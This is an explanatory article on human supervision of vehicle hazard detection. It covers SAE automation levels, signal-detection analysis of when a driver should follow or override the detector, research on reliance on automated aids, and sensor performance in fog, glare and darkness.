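# Human supervision of machine perception in driving: when people follow or override what the vehicle detects

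## What is a person supposed to do when supervising a machine that sees?

A person supervising machine perception in driving is responsible for catching some of the mistakes a vehicle's software makes when detecting pedestrians, other vehicles and obstacles. This supervision takes place in ordinary cars that sound a collision warning, cars that steer themselves while the driver watches, and driverless taxis that send questions to remote staff. The software misses some hazards and reports some that do not exist. People do too, and both people and software make more mistakes in fog, glare and darkness.

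A driver is travelling on an unlit country road in fog. The car is keeping its lane and speed, and the display behind the steering wheel shows an empty road. The driver makes out a dim shape ahead, which could be a person walking, a road sign or a thicker patch of fog. The driver could override the software and brake, but a driver close behind may not stop in time. Carrying on means trusting that the software would have detected a person if one were there. The right choice depends partly on how the software came to show an empty road, and partly on which job the car's design leaves to the driver.

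### How sensor data become a detection

The detector is the part of the vehicle's software that reports whether a road user or obstacle is present. It uses one or more kinds of sensor. A camera records light as a grid of coloured pixels. A radar sends out radio waves and picks up their echoes. The delay gives an object's distance and the shift in frequency gives the speed at which it approaches or recedes, but radar captures only a coarse outline of the object. A lidar times the echoes of laser pulses to build a cloud of points, which traces shapes much more finely than radar does.

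In most current designs, these measurements go into a neural network, a program whose internal settings engineers have tuned on large numbers of labelled examples. The network produces candidates, each with a position, a label such as "pedestrian", and a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how strongly the data match the label. The score is not a probability unless engineers have checked it against what was really there. The software then compares candidates across sensors and over time, since a real pedestrian should appear again a fraction of a second later in nearly the same place. Candidates that pass this check go to the part of the software that plans braking and steering.

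At some point the system has to turn the score into a yes or a no, using a threshold that engineers choose. If a pedestrian blurred by fog and a roadside bush both score 0.4, the car brakes for both with a threshold of 0.3 and for neither with a threshold of 0.5. No threshold can separate them, because only better sensors or a better network can give them different scores. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms (reports of a hazard when there is none) but increases misses (hazards that go unreported), and lowering it does the reverse. Human observers face the same tradeoff, which psychologists describe with two quantities. Sensitivity is how well an observer tells hazard from no hazard, and the decision cutoff is how much evidence the observer requires before reporting a hazard.

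The trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms is harsher on the road than it first appears, because the base rate of hazards, meaning how often one is present, is so low. As an invented example, suppose a detector checks the road ahead 100,000 times, and a pedestrian is in the car's path on ten of those checks. If it catches nine of the ten and raises a false alarm on one empty check in a thousand, it produces nine hits and about a hundred false alarms, so roughly 8% of its alarms are real. If its threshold is lowered so that it catches all ten but raises a false alarm on one empty check in a hundred, the real share drops to about 1%. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (1997) describes the general problem analytically: even a system with a high detection rate and a low false alarm rate can produce alarms of which only a small proportion are true.

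A manufacturer that wants drivers to leave the system switched on has a reason to accept some missed detections. An empty display in fog means only that no possible object scored above the detection threshold, so the road may not be clear.

### Four jobs for the person

Most engineers and regulators describe the division of work between person and machine using the six levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard from an association of engineers. At Level 0 the driver does everything, and at Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed. At Level 2, partial automation, the system does both, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, conditional automation, the system performs the whole driving task within set limits, and the driver may look away but must take over when the system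 requests it. At Level 4 the system doesn't need a person to take over within its limits, and at Level 5 it has no such limits. These limits, called the operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, weather and light in which a system is designed to work.

A level describes a design and the roles that the design assumes, including who should notice an error. It is not evidence of what people do, such as whether anyone will notice the error. A driver who stops paying attention still has the role of driver, as SAE International points out, "even while s/he is neglecting it".

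**Responding to a warning or an automatic brake.** Collision warnings and automatic emergency braking fall outside the levels of driving automation because they act only momentarily and leave the whole driving task with the driver. A driver with only these aids watches the road as any driver would, and learns what the detector has found when a light flashes, a buzzer sounds or the brakes come on. The driver can override the system (act against what it has judged or is doing) by driving on through an alarm or by cancelling automatic braking, which many cars allow with a firm press on the accelerator. Braking when the system has not reacted is also an override, though it is just ordinary driving. Because the driver is already watching, a miss by the detector does harm only if the driver misses the hazard as well. A false alarm is easy to recognise in daylight, but in fog the driver may not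 be able to tell by looking at the road whether an alarm was false.

**Watching a partially automated car** is the job of the driver in the fog scene. The driver sees the road and, in many cars, a display of what the detector has found. Overriding means braking or steering when the car does neither, or pressing the accelerator when the car slows needlessly. SAE International's definition of "supervise" includes monitoring the system, responding to its inappropriate actions and completing any part of the driving it leaves undone. SAE expects the driver to do this without waiting for an alert.

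The driver may get no alert when the system misses something. The standard reserves "system failure" for malfunctions and excludes passing lapses caused by a Level 2 system's inherent design limits. Missing a pedestrian who scores just below the threshold is such a lapse. The software that would have to raise the alarm has not registered the pedestrian, so only the driver can notice the error. Errors without a warning, known as silent failures, recur in investigations of crashes under partial automation.

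A person using a conditionally automated car may be reading a book or looking at a screen while it drives. SAE International's standard requires them to be receptive, which is less demanding than monitoring, just as a person can respond to a fire alarm without having watched it. When the system reaches its limits, it issues a takeover request and keeps driving for at least several seconds so that the person can resume control. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives a snowstorm as a reason for such a request. The person may not look at the road until the request comes. They can also take control unprompted, and the system must then disengage at once, but the design must not depend on their doing so. The standard expects them to feel an evident fault such as a burst tyre, but not to notice if the glass drops out of a side mirror.

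The machine therefore has to detect the trouble first. In fog, it must either detect the dim shape or detect that its sensors are too degraded to pick out shapes, which engineers call degradation detection. If it does neither, the hazard goes unnoticed, because no person is watching the road.

Some carmakers are backing away from this arrangement. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) relayed a German press report that BMW planned to drop its Level 3 system, which let drivers read emails on motorways at up to 60 km/h. Its replacement is a Level 2 assistant that works at up to 130 km/h with hands off the wheel and eyes on the road, and needs only a glance from the driver to confirm a lane change. Mercedes-Benz had already paused its own Level 3 system. S&P Global Mobility (2026) lists Ford, GM and Rivian among the brands extending hands-free Level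 2 to more models and markets. China, by contrast, has begun to allow Level 3 on a small scale. Reuters' *China approves first two level-3 autonomous driving cars from state-owned automakers* (2025) reports that the industry ministry cleared two models for designated areas of Chongqing and Beijing, with speed limits of 50 and 80 km/h. The change at BMW and Mercedes-Benz makes the driver responsible again for noticing errors, and BMW's new assistant works at more than twice the top speed of its Level 3 system.

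A remote assistant gives a driverless vehicle advice or confirmation but does not steer it, unlike a remote driver, who also has the authority to overrule the automation. In an example from SAE International, a Level 4 vehicle stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant, who sees only what the vehicle's cameras send, recognises the object as an empty bag and overrides the false alarm by instructing the vehicle to proceed.

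Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, describes its own service in similar terms. In *Fleet response* (2024), Waymo compares it to phoning a friend and says the automated system remains in control of the vehicle at all times. Ryan McNamara, its head of global operations, wrote in a post quoted by Futurism that the assistants answer requests from the vehicle, and that the system can use or reject their advice. The staffing fits that account. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. With about one assistant for every 43 vehicles, there were too few to watch each car continuously.

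An assistant who waits for requests can correct a vehicle that has stopped for a bag, but has little chance of correcting one that has failed to detect a pedestrian, because a vehicle that detects nothing in its path sends no request. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) raises a related concern about cases where a vehicle or the public needs urgent intervention.

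### Following and overriding, in four cells

At any moment, a hazard is either present or absent, and the detector either reports one or stays silent. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use "compliance" to mean acting when the detector gives an alarm, and "reliance" to mean not acting, or not checking, when it is silent.

| | The detector reports a hazard: to act is compliance | The detector is silent: to do nothing is reliance |
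|---|---|---|
| **A hazard is there** | Hit. Compliance can prevent a crash; an override throws the warning away. | Miss. Reliance leads towards the hazard; only an unprompted override can prevent a crash. |
| **No hazard is there** | False alarm. Compliance means needless braking; an override is right. | Correct silence. Reliance costs nothing; an override means needless braking. |

The driver in the fog cannot tell which row of the right-hand column applies. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007) describes false alarms in collision warning systems as random activations that correspond to no threat. A driver who hears one has the same difficulty with the left-hand column.

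Overreliance is a habit, over many such moments, of following the machine more than its accuracy justifies, and underreliance is a habit of following it less than its accuracy justifies. Both terms cover responses to alarms as well as to silence, so a driver who brakes hard at every buzz from a poor detector is overrelying on it. One bad outcome doesn't prove either habit. A driver who trusts a very accurate detector and encounters its one miss in ten thousand may have been sensible but unlucky, while one who ignores the display altogether may drive for years without harm.

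### Where the questions come from

These difficulties are older than automated cars. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where computers had taken over routine control and operators stood by for emergencies. She argued that a designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much as possible, which leaves the operator with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. This can be an arbitrary collection of tasks, with little thought given to supporting the person who has to do them.

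Monitoring is one of the tasks that automation leaves to people. Bainbridge drew on vigilance research to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching. Someone then has to notice when the alarm fails, and the operator will not do so if it has worked acceptably for a long time. A deeper problem is that operators are asked to check a computer that was installed because it does the job better than they do. Bainbridge thought they could at most judge whether the computer's decisions looked acceptable, not verify them in real time.

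Taking over is no easier. Skills fade without practice, so a once expert operator may be a novice by the time the alarm sounds, and running a plant takes more skill than usual when something is wrong. The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. A driver who looks up from an email has several seconds to build one, while the manual operators Bainbridge described might arrive in the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to do so.

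Driving differs from running an industrial plant in two ways. A plant operator knows the process mainly through instruments, whereas a driver can also see the road through the windscreen. This independent evidence is the best reason to think a driver could catch what the detector misses, though fog removes much of it. Driving also happens faster than most industrial processes. Bainbridge argued that failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built.

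Parasuraman and Riley added four terms to this vocabulary in 1997. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. They attributed disuse commonly to false alarms, which often occur because designers set the alarm threshold without considering the base rate. Abuse is when managers and designers automate without regard to the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product, the same problem Bainbridge described as the operator's leftover task.

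*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each of the two errors that users make. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

The terms misuse (relying on automation too much) and disuse (relying on it too little) imply a right amount of reliance but don't define it. When a driver in fog brakes for a dim shape the detector hasn't reported, whether the driver trusts the detector too little depends on how well each performs in that fog, and on how bad a needless stop is compared with hitting someone.

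## When is it right to follow the machine, and when to override it?

Whether the driver in the fog should brake depends on how well the driver can see, how well the detector works, how often somebody is in the road and how serious each kind of mistake is. Signal detection theory combines these into a rule. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, point out that the same analysis works for a human, a machine or the two together, so a driver's eyes and a car's detector can be measured on the same scale.

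### Two overlapping curves

Suppose a driver glances at the road ahead and gets an impression of how much it looks as if someone is there. The theory treats this impression as a single number. The number varies because a shadow or a thicker patch of fog can look a little like a person, and a person in dark clothes can be hard to see. Over many glances, the numbers from empty roads form a bell-shaped curve, and the numbers from roads with a hazard form a second, overlapping curve further to the right. In the simplest version of the theory, both curves are normal distributions with the same spread.

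Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the observer is guessing. If d′ is 1, the curves overlap heavily, and an observer who draws the line halfway between the peaks catches 69% of hazards but also reports a hazard on 31% of empty roads. If d′ is 3, drawing the line halfway changes those rates to 93% and 7%.

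That line is the decision cutoff. Like the detector's threshold, it sets the balance between misses and false alarms, and moving it doesn't change d′. Cutoff positions below are measured from the midpoint between the peaks, so a negative cutoff is lenient and a positive one is strict.

Parasuraman and colleagues, who proposed a "fuzzy" version of signal detection theory, note that the standard version puts every state of the world into one of two separate categories. Some situations on real roads fit neither, such as a pedestrian at the kerb who may or may not step out.

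### Where the cutoff belongs

The best cutoff depends on the base rate of hazards and on the costs of the two mistakes. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard result, which for two normal curves of equal spread comes to:

best cutoff = ln[ (1 − p)/p × (cost of a needless stop)/(cost of a miss) ] / d′

Here p is the base rate, ln is the natural logarithm, and each cost is the extra harm a wrong decision does compared with the correct one. The cutoff moves right, becoming stricter, when hazards are rare, and left when misses do more harm.

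Suppose a hazard is present in 1 of 1,000 moments and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop. The rarity of the hazard and the severity of a miss almost exactly cancel, so the best cutoff is at the midpoint. If a lorry is following closely and makes a needless stop ten times as bad, the cutoff should move to the right by ln(10)/d′, which is 0.8 for a driver with a d′ of 3 and 2.3 for a driver with a d′ of 1. The decision should therefore depend more on base rates and costs when the driver can't see as well.

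These inputs are hard to determine in practice because the cost ratio is partly a moral judgement and the base rate depends on how finely one divides a journey into moments.

### Adding the detector's output

A detector gives the driver a second piece of evidence. Robinson and Sorkin worked out in 1985 how an ideal observer would use it. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes Robinson and Sorkin's "contingent criterion" model as the most common account of how people work with yes-or-no aids. In this model, after the machine gives its result, the person applies a cutoff to what they see for themselves, lenient if there was an alarm and strict if there wasn't.

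To find the two cutoffs, as Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, explain, one replaces the base rate in the formula with the probability of a hazard given the machine's output. Bayes' theorem supplies that probability. The odds of a hazard after an output are the odds before it multiplied by the output's likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the output occurs with a hazard than without one. For an alarm, the likelihood ratio is the detector's hit rate divided by its false alarm rate. For silence, it is the share of hazards that the detector misses divided by the share of empty moments in which it stays silent. Because the cutoff formula uses a logarithm, the ratio comes out as a separate term:

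cutoff after the output = cutoff without the machine − ln(likelihood ratio) / d′

The d′ in this formula is the driver's. The detector's accuracy determines how much evidence an alarm or a silence provides, and dividing by d′ converts that evidence into a distance on the driver's scale.

The driver's best cutoffs therefore depend on the threshold engineers chose for the detector. Engineers usually pick the threshold that gives the alarm the best balance of hits and false alarms on its own. The analysis in *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) showed that this threshold doesn't give the best performance for the alarm and the person together.

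### The same rule in clear air and in fog

The figures in this example are illustrative, not measurements of any car or driver. In fog, the detector misses more and raises more false alarms, and the driver sees much worse.

| | Clear air | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's hit rate | 95% | 60% |
| Detector's false alarm rate | 1% | 5% |
| Driver's d′ | 3 | 1 |
| Log-likelihood ratio of an alarm | +4.6 | +2.5 |
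| Log-likelihood ratio of silence | −3.0 | −0.9 |
| Shift in the driver's cutoff after an alarm | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Shift in the driver's cutoff after silence | +1.0 | +0.9 |

The machine's silence is 20 to 1 evidence against a hazard in clear air but only 2.4 to 1 in fog, so a driver who thinks somebody is there needs much less evidence to override it in fog. Yet the silence shifts the driver's cutoff for braking by nearly the same distance in both conditions, because fog weakens the driver's evidence too. A typical view of a pedestrian in clear air favours a hazard by about 90 to 1, which easily outweighs the silence. In fog a typical view favours a hazard by only 1.6 to 1, so the driver should override only if the shape looks more like a person than most pedestrians do. This conclusion depends on the earlier assumption about how much worse a miss is than a needless stop. If a miss were 10,000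 times as bad, the fog cutoff would drop by 2.3, and even a faint shape would justify braking.

An alarm is weaker evidence in fog than in clear air, at 12 to 1 instead of 95 to 1, but it should move the driver's cutoff further. In clear air, a driver who follows the rule ignores about half of the false alarms because the driver can see that the road is empty. In fog, the same driver brakes for about 98% of them because the driver can almost never see well enough to justify overriding the alarm.

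*Calculating Optimal d' for Aided Conditions*, the supplement to *Leaving money on the table* by Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), gives formulas for the performance of a person who follows the rule. The overall hit rate is the average of the person's hit rates after an alarm and after silence, weighted by how often each occurs when a hazard is present. The false alarm rate is calculated the same way from cases without a hazard. The next table applies these formulas to the example, with a midpoint cutoff for the driver alone. It also includes a simpler rule, described by Bartlett and McCarley, in which the person acts if either the person or the machine reports a hazard.

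| | Clear air: hazards caught | Clear air: needless stops, per empty moment | Fog: hazards caught | Fog: needless stops, per empty moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 93% | 7% | 69% | 31% |
| Detector alone | 95% | 1% | 60% | 5% |
| Brake if either reports a hazard | 99.7% | 8% | 88% | 34% |
| Two cutoffs | 98% | 1% | 74% | 13% |

No real car could brake in 13% of empty moments, so the comparisons matter here, not the absolute levels. If a hazard is present in 1 of 1,000 moments and a miss is as harmful as 1,000 needless stops, adding a driver who follows the two-cutoff rule removes a little over half of the harm from the detector's errors in clear air. In fog, where the detector performs worse, it removes only about a seventh of the harm.

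Meyer and Kuchar found a similar pattern when they calculated the best d′ that a person and a yes-or-no aid can reach together. Combining the two helps most when they are about equally good. If each has a d′ of 1, the pair can reach about 1.3. A person with a d′ of 1 and an aid with a d′ of 2 can reach only 2.06, hardly better than the aid alone. The fog example is close to the second case, because the detector's d′ is about 1.9. They approximate the combined d′ as √(H² + A² − 0.3HA), where H is the person's d′ and A is the aid's.

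### How much reliance is too much

Terms such as misuse and disuse lack a definition, which the two-cutoff rule provides. Meyer and Kuchar divide the gap a person keeps between the two cutoffs by the gap the rule calls for, with both measured on the log-likelihood scale. A ratio of 1 means the person trusts the aid as much as is warranted. A higher ratio means overreliance, and as it grows, the combined performance of human and machine approaches that of the machine alone. A lower ratio means underreliance, which brings performance closer to that of the human alone.

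The harm from trusting an aid too much or too little depends on how good the aid is. Ignoring a poor aid does almost no harm, but trusting it too much can make a person perform worse than with no aid at all. With a very good aid, the danger is trusting it too little, because the person and machine together can then perform worse than the machine alone. When the two differ greatly in sensitivity, they outperform the better of the two only within a narrow range of trust. People usually adjust their trust in the right direction but by too little. Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues found that people fell furthest short of the best strategy when the aid was most reliable and the task hardest.

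### Few alarms are true, but that is no reason to ignore them

If a hazard is present in 1 of every 1,000 moments, only about 9% of the detector's alarms are true in clear air, and about 1% are true in fog.

Ignoring the alarms because few of them are true would be a mistake. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, a 1% chance of a hazard is enough reason to brake, unless the driver has strong evidence that the road is empty. The low share of true alarms still does harm, because drivers learn from it that alarms are usually wrong.

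Drivers learn the opposite lesson from silence. A hazard is present in about 1 of every 20,000 silent moments in clear air and 1 of every 2,400 in fog. That rate is about eight times as high in fog, but silence is still correct more than 99.9% of the time, so drivers are unlikely to notice the difference from experience alone.

### Where the rule breaks down

The calculations so far assume that whether the detector misses a pedestrian is unrelated to how well the driver can see that pedestrian. Fog makes this unlikely. Someone in dark clothes at the edge of the headlight beam gives both a camera and a human eye little contrast to work with.

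In the fog example, the detector misses 40% of pedestrians and an unaided driver misses 31%. If these misses were independent, the two together would miss about 12%. If the detector also missed everyone the driver missed, they would together miss 31%, the same as the driver alone. In that case, an empty display might reassure a driver who sees nobody, but it would add no evidence that the road is clear. Radar and thermal cameras use different parts of the spectrum from the eye, so their errors may overlap less with the driver's.

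Sorkin and Woods allowed for partly shared noise in their model, and Elvers and Elrif (1997) tested its effect experimentally in *The effects of correlation and response bias in alerted monitor displays*. Participants watched a system for abnormal states with the help of an automatic alarm while also doing a tracking task. The person and the alarm monitored information that was independent, partly independent or dependent. Their joint sensitivity fell as their information became more dependent. At times the alarm did no net good, particularly when more of its information overlapped with the person's, which Elvers and Elrif thought was probably closer to real life. The participants were not driving, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect but does not measure its size for a car in fog.

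The driver also needs to know how reliable the detector is. Douer and Meyer state that the ideal rule assumes perfect knowledge of the machine's properties, but few drivers know the detector's hit rate in the current fog. Suppose the driver in the example realises that their own eyes are worse in fog but still trusts the detector's silence as much as in clear air. The cutoff after silence is then 3.0 instead of the correct 0.9, and the driver would brake for fewer than 1% of the pedestrians that the detector missed, compared with 36% under the correct rule. If the driver trusts both alarms and silence as much as in clear air, Meyer and Kuchar's measure gives a ratio of about 2.3, which means more than twice as much trust as is warranted.

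Even an accurate hit rate is only an average, so it doesn't show whether the machine is right at a given moment. The machine's confidence can help the driver judge that, but a bare yes or no leaves it out. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) analysed how a person should use this confidence. The best policy has a switch-point, the confidence at which the machine is as likely to be right as the person. The person should follow the machine above it and keep their own answer below it. Li and Steyvers also show that a less accurate machine can produce better joint decisions than a more accurate one if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones more sharply.

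Signal detection theory also leaves out time, because it treats a decision as a single look at fixed evidence. A driver approaching a dim shape gets better evidence with every metre but has less road left to stop. Evidence accumulation models account for this by representing evidence as building up until there is enough to act. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* describes one such model, which Strickland and colleagues developed for people advised by automated aids, such as those that warn air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft.

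Drivers don't compute likelihood ratios at the wheel, but they can do some of the weighing in advance. In the fog example, so little visual evidence is needed to justify braking after an alarm that braking whenever it sounds is nearly the same policy. No rule is as simple when the alarm stays silent, because the driver still has to judge the shape. Slowing down before any shape appears makes that judgement less critical, because it gives the driver more time to look and makes both a collision and a sudden stop less dangerous.

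### Telling right advice from wrong

Researchers can also test directly whether a person can tell when the machine is right, rather than whether they can detect the hazard. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a detection task in which correct advice is the signal and incorrect advice is the noise. When advice contradicts the person's first answer, accepting it is a hit if the advice is correct and a false alarm if it is incorrect. The person's d′ then measures how well they separate good advice from bad, while the cutoff describes how willing they are to take advice in general.

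Their model needs four quantities. Let h be the accuracy of the person alone and m the accuracy of the machine. Let R be the rate at which the person accepts right advice after disagreeing with it, and W the rate for wrong advice. If people never change their minds when the machine agrees with them, then:

accuracy with advice = hm + h(1 − m)(1 − W) + (1 − h)mR

The first term covers cases in which the person and the machine are both right from the start. The second covers cases in which the person is right and rejects wrong advice, and the third covers those in which the person is wrong at first but accepts right advice.

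The alternative is to keep the judgements separate. A person and the machine each answer without seeing the other's answer, and if they disagree, a second person, who has seen neither answer, breaks the tie. If the two people are equally able and errors are independent, the accuracy of this method is hm + h²(1 − m) + (1 − h)mh. Comparing this with the formula for advice-taking shows that, when person and machine are equally accurate, taking advice is more accurate only if R − W is greater than 2h − 1. If both are right 80% of the time, the person must accept right advice at a rate more than 60 percentage points higher than wrong advice.

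People fell far short of that. Berger and colleagues reanalysed more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, the person adopted its answer in 34% of cases. When the AI was wrong and the person had been right, the person still switched to its answer in 20% of cases. The difference is 14 percentage points, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.4.

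The independent arrangement was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. Its advantage came from cases in which the AI was right and the first person was wrong, where the tie-breaker agreed with the AI 71% of the time. Tie-breakers did much worse when the AI was wrong, disagreeing with it in only 47% of cases. This is probably because people and machines find some of the same cases difficult, so their errors are again correlated. The tie-breakers were not deferring to the AI, because they had not seen its answer.

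In this comparison, independent judgement did better than AI advice, but not clearly better than the AI alone. Across the datasets, the AI was right and the first person wrong in about 21 of every 100 cases, and the reverse was true in about 13. Going by the average rates, tie-breakers would get about 21 of these 34 disagreements right, the same as always accepting the AI's answer. In some datasets, the independent arrangement beat the AI. However, its results come from combining judgements that people had already made separately, so no group actually worked this way.

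None of the ten datasets involves driving. The method needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and a driver has no colleague to consult. It also relies on people who are good at the task unaided. When Berger and colleagues compared it with AI advice that came with an explanation, it did worse in three of 16 comparisons. All three came from a test of spotting fake hotel reviews, in which unaided people scored 51%, barely better than chance. Drivers in dense fog may also perform poorly unaided.

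The advice-taking model still applies to the driver in one respect. In the two-cutoff example, recognizing when the detector has missed a pedestrian takes the same skill as seeing pedestrians. If the driver's and detector's errors are independent, the driver's d′ is the same for both tasks, 3 in clear air and 1 in fog. If the errors are correlated, the driver's d′ for recognizing the detector's misses is lower, unless the car gives some other clue that the detector is performing poorly.

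The best policy Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found in an online fact-checking experiment divided the work differently. It automated the cases in which the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added negligible benefit over dividing the cases alone. Automatic emergency braking divides the work in roughly this way, since it acts when the detector's evidence is strong and leaves the rest to the driver. In fog, though, the driver often can't see the remaining cases well either.

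## How well do vehicles detect hazards in fog, glare and darkness, and do they know when they cannot?

To judge how much to rely on a detector, drivers need to know how often it is right in the current conditions. Recent tests give usable figures for pedestrians crossing in the dark, but hardly any for fog or low sun. Drivers also need to know when the detector has become less reliable, and a US investigation of Tesla suggests that the car may not warn them in time.

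### What poor visibility does to eyes and sensors

Fog consists of water droplets about a hundredth of a millimetre across. The droplets scatter light away from the path between an object and an observer, and they scatter stray light into it, so the object fades into a grey background. For an eye or a camera in daylight, the remaining contrast is:

contrast at distance d = contrast close up × e^(−βd)

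Here β measures how strongly the fog scatters light. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, so β is about 3 divided by the visibility. If visibility is 100 metres, a pedestrian 50 metres away keeps 22% of their contrast.

Detection is harder for a lidar because its light must cross the fog twice. This doubles the attenuation exponent, so a pedestrian at 50 metres returns only 5% of the light that would come back in clear air. The fog itself also produces echoes. A driver relying on headlights at night has the same problem, since the light travels out and back and the fog reflects some of it into the driver's eyes.

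Radar waves are about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, so they pass through fog almost undisturbed. Raindrops are closer to that size, so heavy rain weakens radar echoes. Radar's main weaknesses, even in clear weather, are that its picture is coarse, a pedestrian reflects much less of the signal than a car does, and a stopped car can be hard to separate from a bridge or sign behind it.

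| | Driver's eye | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fog and dust** | Objects lose contrast with distance | Same loss of contrast | Weaker returns, plus echoes from the droplets or dust | Little effect |
| **Low sun** | Light scatters inside the eye and hides objects near the sun | Pixels near the sun saturate, and dirty glass spreads the glare | Sunlight adds noise | No effect |
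| **Rain** | Water on the windscreen, reflections from the road | Drops on the glass blur the image | Weaker returns, plus echoes from drops | Some loss in heavy rain |
| **Darkness** | Colour and fine detail disappear | The image becomes noisy or blurred | No loss, because it supplies its own light | No effect |

The eye shares many of these weaknesses with the camera, but it copes with a wide range of brightness within one scene, and a driver can lower a visor or lean sideways to see past the sun. Drivers can also usually tell that there is fog, even when they cannot see what is in it.

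### Stopping for a pedestrian at night

Cars have become much better at braking for pedestrians in the dark. In *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), the American motoring federation AAA drove four recent cars (a Honda Accord, a Toyota Camry, a Chevrolet Malibu and a Tesla Model 3) at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing at a right angle. At night they avoided the dummy in 60% of runs, compared with none in AAA's 2019 tests, which followed the same procedure. Test scores from 2019 are therefore a poor guide to how a new car will perform.

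In the remaining 40% of runs the car still hit the dummy, even though the track was straight, flat and dry, with no fog or glare. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so a car that only just stops in time from 25 mph would need about four times the distance from 50 mph. The results also don't distinguish between failing to detect the dummy and detecting it but braking too late.

AAA repeated the runs with the dummy in the high-visibility outfit that road workers and emergency crews wear. By day, the cars avoided it 95% of the time. At night, the results ranged from better avoidance than with ordinary clothes to no detection at all. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, had reported a similar problem earlier in 2025. Two of the three cars in its night tests mostly failed to stop for a dummy wearing reflective strips, while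 the third nearly always stopped. One plausible explanation is that bright strips break up the human outline that the software was trained to recognise.

Reflective clothing can make a person harder for the car to detect while making them easier for the driver to see. A driver who sees a road worker at night should therefore not take the car's lack of reaction as reassurance.

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, added "robustness layers" to its crash-avoidance tests in 2026. These are harder versions of the standard tests, with conditions such as darkness, glare, fog, dirt, roadside clutter and small changes in how the other vehicle moves. Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, measured how some of these layers affect the sensors. They mounted a camera and a long-range radar, of the grade carmakers use, on a saloon.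 A driving robot steered the saloon through encounters with a target car while satellite positioning recorded the target's true position to within 2 centimetres.

Darkness had the largest effect. Euro NCAP sets darkness at 1 lux, about the light of a candle one metre away. In these conditions the camera detected the target much less often than by day and made larger errors about its distance and speed, but the radar showed no significant difference. A change in the target's heading also reduced the camera's detections beyond 100 metres. Neither sensor detected crossing cars early enough to show whether the harder conditions mattered, partly because both had too narrow a view to the side.

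Perez and colleagues, one of whom works for Euro NCAP, concluded that carmakers could meet most of the new requirements by recalibrating their control software, without fitting more accurate sensors. That is plausible for small changes in the other car's movement but less convincing for darkness, because control software can't respond to something no sensor has detected. Radar can make up for a weak camera when the obstacle is a car, but the study included no pedestrians, who are harder for radar to detect.

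The study also did not measure the effects of fog, rain or glare. Euro NCAP expects evidence on those conditions to come mostly from driving on public roads, where testers cannot reproduce the same fog for every car. Perez and colleagues expect weather to have a significant effect, based on earlier research.

### Adding fog to photographs

Researchers can create repeatable fog by adding it to photographs with software. In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) added fog, rain, snow, shadow, sun flare, brightness or darkness to 100 images, 60 of them from dashboard cameras, increasing the strength in steps of 2.5%. For each image, they recorded the strength at which a detector first changed the object's label or location. The detector's robustness score is the average of these strengths over all images.

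Faster R-CNN, a detector designed in 2015, scored highest across the seven conditions, at 71.9%. Detectron2 scored 39.6%. YOLOv11s scored 43.5%, barely above its predecessor YOLOv5s at 43.0%, and did worse than YOLOv5s in snow and shadow, so a newer detector is not necessarily more robust in bad weather. These are public models, so the scores don't describe the software in any production car.

Pettersen and Zhu suggest that the scores can set safe limits. Faster R-CNN failed at an average fog strength of 70%, and they infer that relying on it in thicker fog would be dangerous. That limit is too high, because the detector must have failed on many images in thinner fog. For Detectron2, the failure points in fog had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The strength of the artificial fog also has no known relation to visibility in metres, so a carmaker could not yet use the score to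 set a limit for real roads.

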